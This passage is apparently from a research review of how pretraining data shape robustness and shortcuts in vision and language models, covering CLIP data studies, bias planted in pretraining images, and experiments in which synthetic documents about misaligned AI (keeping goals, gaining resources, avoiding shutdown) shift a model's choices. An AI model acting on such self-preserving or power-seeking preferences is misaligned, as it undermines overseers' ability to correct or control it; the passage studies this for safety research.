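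Earlier work had ruled out dataset size as the explanation, since training on a random subset of the same data lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged. To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues needed images with both captions and class labels, so they recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one network to match these photographs with their captions and another to predict their class labels. The two were about equally robust, and both were much less robust than OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from the text half of CLIP raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

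Fang and colleagues also tried the reverse, removing most of the language from a dataset on which CLIP training does produce robustness. They used YFCC-15M, which has about 15 million captioned images from Flickr. They first trained a network to learn features from the images alone, then fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier on the 1.7 million images whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class.

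| Training on YFCC-15M | Accuracy on ImageNet | Average accuracy on shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| Images only, then class names found in captions | 35.7% | 18.8% |

The two models had similar effective robustness, and both were more robust than models trained on ImageNet. Changing the prompts in over a hundred ways helped no more than mixing in random guesses, which raises effective robustness only by lowering ordinary accuracy. Contrastive losses used on ImageNet alone gave little or no benefit. That left the content of the training data as the main cause of the robustness.

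Fang and colleagues attribute CLIP's advantage to the greater diversity of its training data, but they compared only two kinds of data, so they could not show which property of the data mattered. They also used ImageNet as the ordinary test throughout, and Shi and colleagues later found that some of CLIP's apparent advantage depends on that choice.

### Six sources of captioned images

In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) extended the comparison to six sources of captioned images. They trained the same kind of CLIP model on 5 to 15 million pairs from each source and tested each model zero-shot, so no fine-tuning data could affect the result.

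| Shifted test set | Sources that gave the most robust models |
|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2, new photographs much like the originals | No clear difference |
| Sketches | Shutterstock, a stock photo site |
| Artistic renditions | Shutterstock and two general web collections (LAION and Conceptual Captions) |
| ObjectNet, objects in unusual settings and positions | RedCaps, from the forum site Reddit |

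No source was best on every shift, and the more carefully curated sources, such as Wikipedia, did not always beat those with minimal filtering. A model's performance on unfamiliar images therefore depended on which web images it was pretrained on, as relocation predicts.

Nguyen and colleagues found that mixing image-text pairs from Flickr and LAION did not combine the two sources' strengths, as it might have if each source had simply been too narrow to remove underspecification. For a given distribution shift, a model trained on 7.5 million pairs from each source was less robust than one trained on 15 million pairs from the better source, but more robust than one trained on 15 million from the worse source. Training on all 30 million pairs also gave intermediate robustness. When they varied the proportions, robustness moved smoothly from one source's level to the other's.

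Adding a new source to the pretraining data can make a model less robust to a particular shift, even if all the earlier data is kept. Averaging the outputs of two models, each trained on one source, gave about the same robustness as training one model on the mixture, so a developer could use averaging to predict the effect of a new source without retraining on everything. However, these datasets are small compared with the 400 million image-text pairs used for the original CLIP, and a much larger model might combine its sources better.

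### Quantity and content after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning could make these differences between sources matter less. Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, pretrained networks on different sets of labelled images and fine-tuned them on iWildCam, 129,000 photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. The test for distribution shift used photographs from cameras absent from the training data.

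The amount of pretraining data mattered most. Pretraining on 5,000 images gave about the same robustness as no pretraining, but 25,000 images gave a clear improvement. The subject of the images made little difference. ImageNet has about 600 classes of objects and 400 of animals, with roughly 600,000 images in each group. Networks pretrained only on objects were about as robust at recognising animals as networks pretrained only on animals. When the total number of images was fixed, using more classes with fewer images each also made no difference.

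More drastic changes to the content of the pretraining data did affect robustness. Pretraining on computer-generated fractals gave much less robustness than pretraining on natural images, even with ten times as many fractals. Merging the 1,000 ImageNet labels into five broad ones also reduced the robustness gain but did not eliminate it.

These results suggest that any reasonably large set of natural images may be enough for some tasks, as removal predicts. However, Ramanujan and colleagues used a large fine-tuning set and measured average performance on new cameras. Two networks with equal scores on that test could still rely on different shortcuts. To find out, researchers have to know which shortcut the pretraining data encourage and test for it.

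### Planting a bias in the pretraining data

*On Catastrophic Inheritance of Large Foundation Models* (Chen, Raj and colleagues, 2024) defines "catastrophic inheritance" as the harm that flawed pretraining data cause in downstream tasks. The paper cites experiments in which wrong labels in the pretraining data always lowered accuracy on test data that differed from the downstream training data, but lowered accuracy on similar test data only when more than 10% of the labels were wrong. A developer who tested only on similar data could miss the harm from a smaller share of wrong labels.

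The tennis-ball experiment in the theory section comes from Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*. In their most controlled experiments, they planted a bias themselves. They added a small yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet, left the labels unchanged, and pretrained a network on the result. They then fine-tuned it on other image datasets that contained no yellow squares, and did the same with a network pretrained on unaltered images. Finally, they added the square $T$ to test images and measured how often it made a correct classifier $C$ wrong:

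$$\Pr\left[\,C(T(x))\neq y \mid C(x)=y\,\right]$$

When Salman and colleagues froze the pretrained features and trained only a new last layer, the network with the planted bias was more sensitive to the square on every new task. Full fine-tuning reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. On CIFAR-10, the reduction from full fine-tuning was larger in other network designs than in the main one, ResNet-18.

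Adding the square to more dog images made the pretrained network more sensitive to it, but did not consistently do the same to the fine-tuned networks. The bias transferred even when only a small share of the images was altered. A bias that is rare in the pretraining data may therefore still be harmful.

Salman and colleagues then added yellow squares to the fine-tuning images too, spread evenly across the classes so that the square no longer predicted the class. This removed the bias with full fine-tuning, but some of it remained with frozen features.

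### Why frozen features keep the bias

The two-layer network from the previous section reproduces this pattern. Suppose $d$ is 1 for a dog and −1 for a cat, and $q$ is 1 if the image has a yellow square and 0 otherwise. Pretraining has merged $d$ and $q$ into one feature, $b_1d+b_2q$ with $b=(1,1)$. The last layer multiplies this feature by $v$, which starts at 0, and the target is 2 for dogs and −2 for cats. The table shows how much a yellow square changes the output after training with squared error.

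| Fine-tuning images | Frozen features | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| No squares | 2 | 1.25 |
| Squares on half the dogs and half the cats | 1.33 | 0 |

If the data contains no squares, $b_2$ doesn't change, and squares have a smaller effect after full fine-tuning only because $v$ ends up smaller, as it did with the shadows. If both classes have squares, full fine-tuning can reduce $b_2$ to zero. This is impossible when the feature is frozen, because any $v$ that makes the model respond to dogs also makes it respond to squares.

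Freezing the features preserves a bias when the pretrained network has merged the intended feature with the shortcut. Kirichenko and colleagues could remove shortcuts by retraining only the last layer because their networks represented the bird and the background separately enough for the new layer to rely on the bird alone.

### Biases without artificial marks

Salman and colleagues also used more natural biases. In one experiment, the pretraining images showed dogs, but not cats, together with people. The network was still highly sensitive to people even after full fine-tuning on 485 dog and 485 cat images with no people in them.

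In another experiment, they pretrained two networks to tell old faces from young ones in CelebA, one on a biased set and one on a comparison set. The biased set had 4,000 old men and 4,000 young women, but only 1,000 young men and 1,000 old women. The comparison set had 2,500 faces from each group. They then fine-tuned both networks on 10,000 other faces, half old and half young. In one version, all the fine-tuning faces were women's.

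The all-female set gives no information about how to treat men, so the theory suggests that some bias would survive. But bias also survived when the fine-tuning set had 2,500 faces from each of the four groups, both with frozen features and with full fine-tuning. The network with biased pretraining was still more sensitive to gender than the other network. Balanced data did not erase the effect of pretraining, at least with 10,000 images and 20 passes through them.

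### How much fine-tuning data corrects an inherited bias

Wang and Russakovsky (2023) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*. They pretrained one network to classify the gender of CelebA faces, which gave it strongly gendered features, and three control networks to detect hats, bangs or chubby faces. They fully fine-tuned each on 1,024 images to recognise one of 11 other attributes. They measured bias as the difference between women and men in the rate of false positives, such as detecting bags under the eyes of people who have none.

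The gendered network was more biased than all three controls on four of the 11 attributes: earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes. It was no more biased on the other seven. It was more likely to inherit bias when gender predicted the attribute well in the fine-tuning data, and when the attribute was harder to see than gender.

The difference in bias between the gendered network and the control also depended on the number of fine-tuning images. For earrings, the two were about equally biased after roughly 512 images. For bags under the eyes, this took about 4,096. When datasets were small, networks trained from scratch were less biased than either pretrained network, but also much less accurate.

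Wang and Russakovsky then tried to correct the bias by changing the mix of fine-tuning images. They used MoCo, a network pretrained without labels, and a task in which women made up 20% of the people with bags under their eyes. The test set kept this proportion throughout. AUC measures how well the model ranks faces with eye bags above faces without them, and a perfect score is 1.

| Women among fine-tuning images with the attribute | AUC | Difference in false positives |
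|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | −0.46 |
| 30% | 0.88 | −0.27 |
| 40% | 0.85 | −0.05 |

A shift of 10 percentage points cut the gap by about 40% without reducing accuracy. A developer who cannot collect more images can instead give some of the existing ones more weight, which has a similar but smaller effect, reducing the gap from 0.45 to 0.34. With only 128 fine-tuning images, reducing the gap required a stronger correction.

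However, not all of this gap came from pretraining, because the uncorrected fine-tuning images also linked gender to the attribute. The table shows that fine-tuning data can control the total bias, whatever its source, but not how much of an inherited bias a 10-point change can remove.

Wang and Russakovsky found a similar result when the pretraining data lacked some kinds of example. They fine-tuned networks on 128 images of household objects and tested them on Dollar Street, a collection of photographs from homes around the world with a wide range of incomes. When 10% of the fine-tuning images came from Dollar Street, a network pretrained on ImageNet scored 8.4%, and one pretrained on a more geographically diverse collection scored 13.1%. Raising the Dollar Street share to 20%, about 13 more images, brought the ImageNet network to 21.7%, a larger gain than the one from changing the pretraining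 set.

They suggest that freezing layers led Salman and colleagues to find more persistent bias. This can explain part of the difference, but Salman and colleagues also found that the gender bias survived full fine-tuning on balanced faces. The tasks, networks and measures of bias also differed. In both sets of results, an inherited bias is most likely to survive when the fine-tuning data are scarce or contain little information about the shortcut.

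### Pretraining on text about AI

Few experiments of this kind exist for language models because pretraining a large one several times is very expensive. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text about AI. They wanted to know whether a model trained on many descriptions of misbehaving AI systems comes to act like them when told it is an AI assistant.

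*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a form of underspecification. It argues that models learn many personas from pretraining, and that fine-tuning can select one that fits the fine-tuning data but behaves in ways the developers didn't intend on other inputs. This argument is an interpretation of earlier experiments. Tice and colleagues directly tested how pretraining influences which persona fine-tuning selects.

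One model learned from ordinary web text. Another learned from the same text after most documents about AI and about hostile non-human characters, 9.3% of the pretraining documents, were removed and other documents were repeated to make up the difference. The other two models learned from the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and stories written by other language models. AI systems in high-stakes situations chose the action their developers would want in one set of synthetic documents and a harmful action in the other.

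The test had 4,174 questions that each described a situation and offered two actions. The misaligned action would help an AI keep its goals, gain resources or avoid being shut down. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. Tice and colleagues wrote no documents for the other 1,503, to see whether the effect would carry over to them. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any post-training.

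| Text about AI in pretraining | Questions covered by the documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The documents about aligned AI had a very large effect, including on the held-out questions. The evidence that documents about misaligned AI do harm is weaker. Choosing at random would give 50%, so the models that scored 45% and 51% may have had little preference either way. The documents about misaligned AI also made no difference on the held-out questions. Removing text about AI helped, but much less than adding documents about aligned AI.

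### What remained after post-training

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations followed by 270,000 comparisons between better and worse answers. When a system prompt also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, while the model pretrained with added documents about aligned AI chose it 9% of the time. This gap of 25 percentage points was down from 36 before post-training.

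This supports relocation, since models with identical post-training behaved differently because of their pretraining data. But the post-training data may have left much of the tested behavior unspecified, as its safety examples mostly concerned users asking for dangerous or toxic content, while the test concerned deception and the pursuit of power. More relevant post-training could have narrowed the gap between the models further.

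The content of the added documents did not always predict the direction of their effect. After post-training, the model trained with added documents about misaligned AI did better than the one trained with ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen more bad behaviour may represent it more clearly, which would make it easier to suppress in post-training. But when they added such documents only late in pretraining, some of the increase in misalignment lasted through post-training.

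Tice and colleagues did only one pretraining run per condition because of cost. They cite the stability of the PolyPythias models across seeds, but those models were stable in general ability, which is different from a preference between two actions. Seed variation is unlikely to explain a drop as large as the one from 45% to 9%, but it could explain the 6-point rise with documents about misaligned AI.

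The test was also simple, since the models only had to choose the better of two written options. This is easier than behaving well during a long task, but the models were too weak for more realistic tests. Pretraining on documents about aligned AI did not protect against emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model misbehave much more widely.

### Exposure in pretraining and the spread of a behaviour

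In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) studied whether pretraining affects how far such misbehaviour spreads. They used an artificial language, which made it practical to pretrain GPT-2 small several times on different data. Each input consists of a sequence of "steps", each a short string of tokens, and a task label. The data cover 12 tasks and eight domains, and the domain determines which steps tend to follow one another.

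Each task has two valid answers, called variants. In the easiest task, the first variant is the last step of the sequence and the second variant is the first step. In the hardest, the steps belong to two hidden groups, and each variant lists all the steps from one group. Askin and colleagues call the second variant "misaligned", but the label is arbitrary, and neither variant is harmful.

They pretrained four models on data in which the second variant made up between 32.5% and 100% of the examples, then fine-tuned each model to give the first variant in all domains and tasks. Next, they trained each model for eight steps to give the second variant on one task in one domain. They measured how often the model then gave the second variant on all other combinations of task and domain, and divided that rate by the rate on the combination they had just trained.

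| Task used in the last stage | Second variant elsewhere, from lowest to highest pretraining share | Ratio to the rate on the trained combination |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 15% to 18%, with no clear trend | 0.27 to 0.31, with no clear trend |
| Hardest | About 7%, rising to 15% | 0.20, rising to 0.37 |

For the hard task, the rate on the trained combination rose only from about 35% to 41% (calculated from the table), while the spread to other combinations roughly doubled. More exposure in pretraining changed how the model generalised from the same fine-tuning data. Askin and colleagues suggest that a model needs this exposure to build the features that a hard task shares across domains, but can learn an easy task well with less.

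Another possible explanation is that some of the difference existed before the last stage, because fine-tuning on the first variant had worked less well in models with more exposure to the second. At the 100% setting, the model had never seen the first variant during pretraining. For this experiment, Askin and colleagues report how often the model gave the second variant after the last stage, but not how much that rate had risen since the stage before, so their figures don't rule this out. With four pretraining runs and two tasks, the result is also suggestive at best about hard tasks in general, and they say it remains open whether the pattern holds for natural language.

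### How few examples can override a prior

In Tice and colleagues' experiment, most of the effect of pretraining remained after post-training on millions of examples. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that fewer than 200 examples can be enough to override such an effect if they bear directly on the choice. Midtraining is a late stage of pretraining on a smaller, selected set of documents.

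The experiment used an invented world in which an AI dispatcher assigns ships to trade routes. Each model was midtrained on one of two sets of documents. One set described dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and the other described dispatchers who maximise profit. Each model was then trained to follow instructions and trained on 8,192 examples of the dispatching task. In the basic version, the charter and profit always favoured the same ship, so the examples fit both motives equally well. The test used cases in which the two motives favoured different ships.

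The next table gives results for GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, after 190 million tokens of midtraining.

| Motive in midtraining | Fine-tuning examples | Test choices that followed the midtrained motive |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | All ambiguous | 90% |
| Charter | 2% favour profit | 13% |
| Profit | All ambiguous | 92% |
| Profit | 2% favour the charter | 46% |

When the examples were ambiguous, midtraining almost completely determined the choice. This is clear evidence for relocation in a fairly large, recent model. Replacing 164 of the 8,192 examples reversed the preference for the charter and brought the preference for profit close to even. Baines and colleagues found the same sensitivity in models with 12 and 27 billion parameters and with different amounts of midtraining.

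This sensitivity helps a developer who knows which motive is right and can supply a few examples, but it makes midtraining a less reliable safeguard, because a few mistaken examples could undo its effect.

The change was not apparent in ordinary conversation. The charter-trained models with and without the 2% of conflicting examples knew the charter about equally well and were about equally likely to say they preferred rules to profit, but one followed the charter 90% of the time and the other 13%.

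The amount of fine-tuning data therefore does not reliably predict how much of a pretrained preference will remain. Millions of conversations on other subjects may leave the preference mostly intact, while a few examples can reverse it if the model already has the features for both rules. If the model lacks those features, even relevant data may not help, as in Yang and Park's models that lacked a shared map.

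The effect of charter midtraining also depends on the training method that follows. After ordinary fine-tuning on ambiguous examples, a 26-billion-parameter model with charter midtraining followed the charter 34 percentage points more often than a control. After reinforcement learning on the same task without written reasoning, the difference was only 8 points. When the model reasoned in writing, it often cited the charter, sometimes word for word, but then chose the more profitable ship.

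### Synthetic documents and small models

Synthetic documents make these experiments affordable, but they differ from ordinary pretraining text in ways that could exaggerate the effect. Tice and colleagues generated an average of about 2,800 documents for each question they covered, and each document showed the AI choosing one action and explained why it rejected the other. Few subjects are covered so consistently on the web. The result for filtered web text is better evidence of how ordinary text affects a model, although the filtering removed many kinds of document at once.

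The timing of the added documents also matters. Tice and colleagues obtained most of the benefit by adding documents about aligned AI only in the last 1% of base-model training, with less than a tenth as many synthetic tokens. After post-training, this model scored within about 2 points of the one trained on such documents throughout. So a developer can change a model's preferences without repeating all of pretraining, and experiments that add documents late may overstate the influence of similar text scattered through the earlier data.

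The documents' content can matter more than their number. In another experiment, Baines and colleagues demonstrated only five of the seven clauses in the dispatchers' charter during fine-tuning. The models learned those five almost perfectly with or without midtraining. On the other two, midtraining raised GLM-4.5-Air's score from 19% to 53% and a 27-billion-parameter model's from 26% to 37%. The gains shrank when they replaced the documents that showed models following these two clauses with the same amount of text that only described the behaviour. Much of the effect therefore came from examples in the midtraining data, so a developer could not rely on a description of the intended rule to settle cases that no example covers.

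Small models can also mislead in the other direction. Baines and colleagues found that midtraining had no effect on the behaviour of a 4-billion-parameter model at any amount they tried, up to 50 million tokens. If they had tested only that model, they would have concluded that this kind of data does not matter.

A preliminary experiment in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) used real pretraining data and a larger model. It continued pretraining a partly trained 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on each of three selections from the model's original data. With a random selection, the model kept switching between matching surface patterns and generalising on a test chosen in advance. With data that had encouraged one of these behaviours in the original run, the model settled into that behaviour. The experiment used only one test. It also included no fine-tuning, so it does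 not show whether the behaviour would last through later training.

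## Surveys of released models

Most experiments on pretraining data use small models or add the new data late. But researchers can also run the same stress test on all of the hundreds of pretrained models that developers have already released. Such a survey covers more pretraining sets, and often larger models, than one laboratory could afford in an experiment.

The weakness of surveying released models is that they differ in many ways at once. A developer who collects more data often also trains a larger network, with a newer objective and better filtering. If the larger models are more robust, any of these differences could be the cause. Developers also tend to release only one run of each design, so a gap between two models may partly reflect the pretraining seed. Comparing only models that differ in a single respect reduces the problem, but few released models can be matched this closely.

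### CLIP on shifted versions of ImageNet

In 2021, CLIP became the main example of robustness gained through pretraining. Its zero-shot accuracy matched that of a standard network on ImageNet and far exceeded it on shifted versions of the test, such as sketches. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) tested OpenCLIP, a public collection of CLIP-type models, on five natural shifts and also found that the zero-shot models were the most robust. Fine-tuning them on ImageNet reduced but did not eliminate this advantage. In their controlled tests, Fang and colleagues traced this robustness mainly to the content of CLIP's training data.

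The test sets that are unusual compared with ImageNet may be ordinary compared with the web. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, examined LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images that others had used to reproduce CLIP. They found near-duplicates of 3.1% of the test sketches in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet. CLIP's accuracy was 35% on sketches with no close counterpart in its training data and up to 69% on duplicated ones.

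To test how much this similarity mattered, Mayilvahanan and colleagues retrained CLIP without the most similar images. They added ImageNet to a deduplicated half of LAION-400M, then dropped every training image that resembled a test sketch more closely than any ImageNet photograph did. This removed 8.3 million of 201 million images. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training data | ImageNet | Sketches | Artistic renditions |
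|---|---|---|---|
| LAION and ImageNet | 68.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 |
| Without the images closest to the sketches | 68.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 |
| Without the images closest to any of six test sets | 68.1 | 44.1 | 67.9 |

A model with the same ordinary accuracy but trained only on ImageNet would be expected to score about 14% on the sketches. Close matches therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

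However, the pruned data still contained many sketches. If the test set had a sketch of a dog, Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed similar sketches of dogs but kept sketches of other animals and objects. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) describes a stricter test that used a classifier to separate photographs from drawings and other renditions. A CLIP model trained only on the 57 million images classed as photographs did much worse on renditions. So CLIP seems to need some sketches in its training data, though not necessarily close matches to the test sketches.

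In the theory section's terms, sketches are an out-of-support shift for an ImageNet model but largely an in-support shift for CLIP. This gives some support to the removal hypothesis, since broad data cover cases that a narrow dataset lacks. But the test sets were designed around the weaknesses of ImageNet models, and CLIP could have learned other shortcuts from the web that those tests do not detect. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) also found that CLIP was not robust to synthetic shifts or to images deliberately altered to fool it.

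### Animals in common and uncommon backgrounds

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built a dataset called CounterAnimal to test shortcuts that CLIP itself had learned. It contains photographs of 45 kinds of animal from the nature-observation site iNaturalist. They labelled the background of each photograph by hand, then had a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M classify the photographs using the 1,000 ImageNet class names. They kept the animals for which accuracy varied by more than 5 percentage points between backgrounds. For each animal, the photographs with the highest-accuracy background went into the easy group (7,174 in total) and those with the lowest-accuracy background went into the hard group (5,926).

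The model's average accuracy across all 45 animals fell from 67.1% on the easy photographs to 37.0% on the hard ones. For example, it recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% of those on grass, and 87.8% of vultures against the sky but 41.8% of those in trees.

Every other CLIP model in the main comparison also did worse on the hard photographs, by 9 to 24 points. The drop was smaller for larger models. Among those trained on LAION-2B, which has about 2 billion images, it ranged from 20.0 points for the smallest vision transformer with 16-pixel patches to 10.6 for the largest model. More data of the same kind helped little, as the drop for that smallest transformer was 20.9 points when trained on LAION-400M and 20.0 on LAION-2B. Models trained on the more strictly filtered collections DataComp and DFN had smaller drops, of about 9 to 10 points for a large transformer, compared with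 16.0 for the same design trained on LAION-2B.

A more accurate model may show a smaller drop even if it relies on the background just as much. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with effective robustness and reached the same conclusions about size, quantity and filtering.

Surprisingly, ImageNet models lost less accuracy than many CLIP models from the easy photographs to the hard ones. For example, two networks with the same ViT-B/16 design both score 85.0% on the easy photographs. On the hard ones, the network trained on ImageNet scores 75.0%, and the CLIP model trained on DFN data scores 70.6%.

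### Whether the selection produced the result

Wang and colleagues selected the hard photographs by looking for a CLIP model's errors, so other CLIP models may do badly on them simply because they resemble that model. In an appendix, they repeated the procedure using a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet to choose the groups. The table shows the drop in accuracy from easy to hard photographs, in percentage points. ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32 are similar vision transformers that divide an image into patches 16 and 32 pixels wide, respectively.

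| Model | Groups chosen with CLIP | Groups chosen with an ImageNet model |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION-400M (used for the first selection) | 30.2 | 19.7 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, LAION-2B | 20.0 | 16.5 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, DFN-2B | 14.4 | 14.6 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet (used for the second selection) | 15.4 | 27.7 |
| ViT-B/32, ImageNet | 15.5 | 22.9 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 10.0 | 18.4 |

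The ranking mostly reversed, so CounterAnimal doesn't show that CLIP models rely on backgrounds more than ImageNet models do. It suggests that the two kinds of model have different weaknesses, and that models with similar training share them, as relocation predicts. A developer who switched from an ImageNet model to CLIP would exchange one set of shortcuts for another, and a test designed for the old set could make the switch look like a pure improvement.

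These weaknesses count as shortcuts only if the background causes the errors. Wang and colleagues offer some indirect evidence. They searched LAION-5B, a still larger collection, for each animal and counted the backgrounds in the 100 closest images. They found 17 polar bears on snow and one on grass. The easy background was more common than the hard one for most animals, but not for arctic foxes and several others. Many of the counts were very small.

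Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, argue that backgrounds explain little of the gap. They divided each image into regions, blocked the model's attention to one region at a time, and measured how much this weakened the match with the predicted label. They counted an error as background-driven if the regions that mattered most lay mainly in the background. The CLIP model they examined misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones, but the background-driven share was nearly the same in both groups, at 6.2% and 7.3%. In most errors, the model confused similar animals, for example by labelling a jaguar as a cheetah.

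This method could miss part of the background's influence because it looks for evidence in favour of the wrong label. Suppose a model relies partly on snow to recognise polar bears. If a polar bear is on grass, the model might use its shape and choose another kind of bear. The bear would then be the important region, so Agarwal and colleagues would count the error as a confusion between animals, even though snow would have prevented it.

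Isolating the animal from its background avoids this problem. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports that, for two CLIP models trained on filtered data, doing so left the gaps almost unchanged, at about 10 and 6 points. For those models, something else must make the hard photographs harder, such as the animal's pose or size in the picture. The CounterAnimal drops are probably upper limits on the effect of background.

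Agarwal and colleagues used an image-editing model to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 different settings, aiming to change only the background. CLIP's accuracy was on average 23.8 points lower than on the original photographs. The drop varied by class, from almost nothing to more than 50 points. The editing may also have altered the objects, which would add to the drop.

Larger models did not clearly rely less on these backgrounds. Among three sizes trained on LAION-2B, accuracy rose from 59.7% to 61.6%, but the share of errors driven by the background stayed between 16% and 18%. Larger models may therefore do better on CounterAnimal partly because they are better at telling similar animals apart. In *From What to How* (2025), however, larger versions of CLIP were consistently better at distinguishing images of a class from images that contained only something associated with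 it.

### Objective or data

CLIP and ImageNet models differ in both their training objective and their data, so the survey doesn't establish which causes their different weaknesses. Wang and colleagues studied the objective separately by fine-tuning CLIP on pictures of nine kinds of object. In 80% of the training pictures, the background had a colour specific to the object's class. This link did not hold in the test pictures. The table gives accuracy in percent for a ViT-B/16 network.

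| Training on the coloured pictures | Colours as in training | Link broken |
|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 73.1 | 71.2 |
| CLIP's objective, with captions naming the object | 97.9 | 21.0 |
| Ordinary classification | 94.8 | 1.3 |

CLIP's objective looks somewhat safer here, but with a ResNet-50 the order was reversed, with 0.8% for CLIP's objective and 5.3% for ordinary classification. Neither objective gave much protection against the shortcut. Before fine-tuning, the background colour had almost no effect on the model, presumably because these colours were unrelated to the objects in its pretraining data. A few passes over data with a strong shortcut changed that. Because the experiment tested fine-tuning, it is only indirect evidence about CLIP's objective in pretraining.

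### Model size across 194 models

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, July 2026) is the largest survey so far. It reports zero-shot results for 194 public models that match images with text. The models span 16 families and 24 training datasets, and have between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters.

Sarridis and colleagues measured ordinary accuracy on ImageNet and worst-group accuracy on two datasets with shortcuts, CelebA and UrbanCars. In CelebA, the shortcut is gender. In UrbanCars, the task is to tell urban types of car, such as sedans, from country types, such as pickup trucks. Each car appears on an urban or country background, next to an urban or country object, such as a traffic light or a cow. The type of car, background and object form eight groups, and a model does well on all of them only if it ignores both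 the background and the object.

The next table shows rank correlations across the models.

| Property | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of training dataset | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

On CelebA, pretraining seems to favour the intended rule. The best zero-shot model had a worst-group accuracy of 89.2%, about the same as the 88% to 89% reached by earlier methods that used group labels to correct a fine-tuned network. The zero-shot models were not trained on CelebA's training set, in which blond men are rare, and the prompt specified which feature to use. Fine-tuning results from Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that much of this advantage can disappear once a model is trained on the biased set.

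ImageNet accuracy is a poor predictor of worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. Three models that scored between 83.0% and 85.0% on ImageNet had worst-group accuracies of 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4%. The model with the highest ImageNet accuracy scored 73.6%, almost 13 points below the best of the three.

To isolate the effect of size, Sarridis and colleagues compared larger and smaller models that shared a family, training data, image resolution and patch size. Across 26 comparisons, the larger model scored an average of 2.6 points higher on ImageNet, 0.6 lower on CelebA and 4.2 lower on UrbanCars.

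The loss on UrbanCars is much less certain than the gain on ImageNet, where the larger model scored higher in 25 of 26 comparisons. On UrbanCars, it scored higher in 12, lower in 13 and the same in one, with changes ranging from −48 to +35 points. These changes have a standard deviation of about 24 points, so the standard error of the average would be nearly 5 points even if all 26 comparisons were independent, which they aren't, because many share a model. The average loss also comes entirely from SigLIP and SigLIP 2, two Google families. Their nine comparisons average a loss of 14.9 points, while the other 17 average a gain of 1.5. The evidence therefore supports the claim that size doesn't reliably help on UrbanCars, but not that it hurts.

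The prompts add more noise. UrbanCars has two possible answers, so random guessing would score 50%, but some models scored about 30% on their worst group. A model that predicted urban car types too often, regardless of the image, would get many country cars wrong even if the background had no effect on its predictions. When Sarridis and colleagues used a different set of 80 prompt templates, the correlation between model size and worst-group accuracy rose from 0.05 to 0.19.

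The breakdown by group is better evidence about shortcuts. The correlation between model size and performance was 0.52 when the background and the other object both matched the car, but 0.16 when both conflicted with it. A general tendency to favour one answer should affect both kinds of picture, so this difference suggests that larger models do better partly because they make better use of context. The correlation between dataset size and performance was nearly the same for both groups, at 0.53 and 0.54.

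### How much curation explains

Sarridis and colleagues conclude that the size and curation of the training data predict robustness better than model size does. Their most striking example is a 25-point gap on UrbanCars between models trained on two datasets of about 2 billion images each. They attribute the gap to curation alone, but their other averages make this doubtful.

| Dataset | Description | ImageNet (%) | UrbanCars, worst group (%) |
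|---|---|---|---|
| DFNDR-2B | Filtered and "reinforced" | 78.4 | 78.7 |
| DFN-2B | Filtered | 79.9 | 62.8 |
| LAION-2B | Loosely filtered | 71.8 | 62.2 |
| DataComp-1B | Filtered | 77.3 | 62.0 |
| CommonPool-1B | Unfiltered | 54.0 | 62.0 |
| CommonCrawl-2.5B | Described as unfiltered | 75.0 | 54.1 |

The 25-point gap is between the first and last rows. DFNDR-2B differs from DFN-2B in what its developers call dataset reinforcement, which adds information from other trained models to the images and captions. Models trained on DFN-2B, which is filtered but not reinforced, score 16 points lower than those trained on DFNDR-2B. The DFNDR-2B models also seem to be nearly the same set as the MobileCLIP2 family, whose average is almost identical, so the architecture and training recipe could explain some of their advantage.

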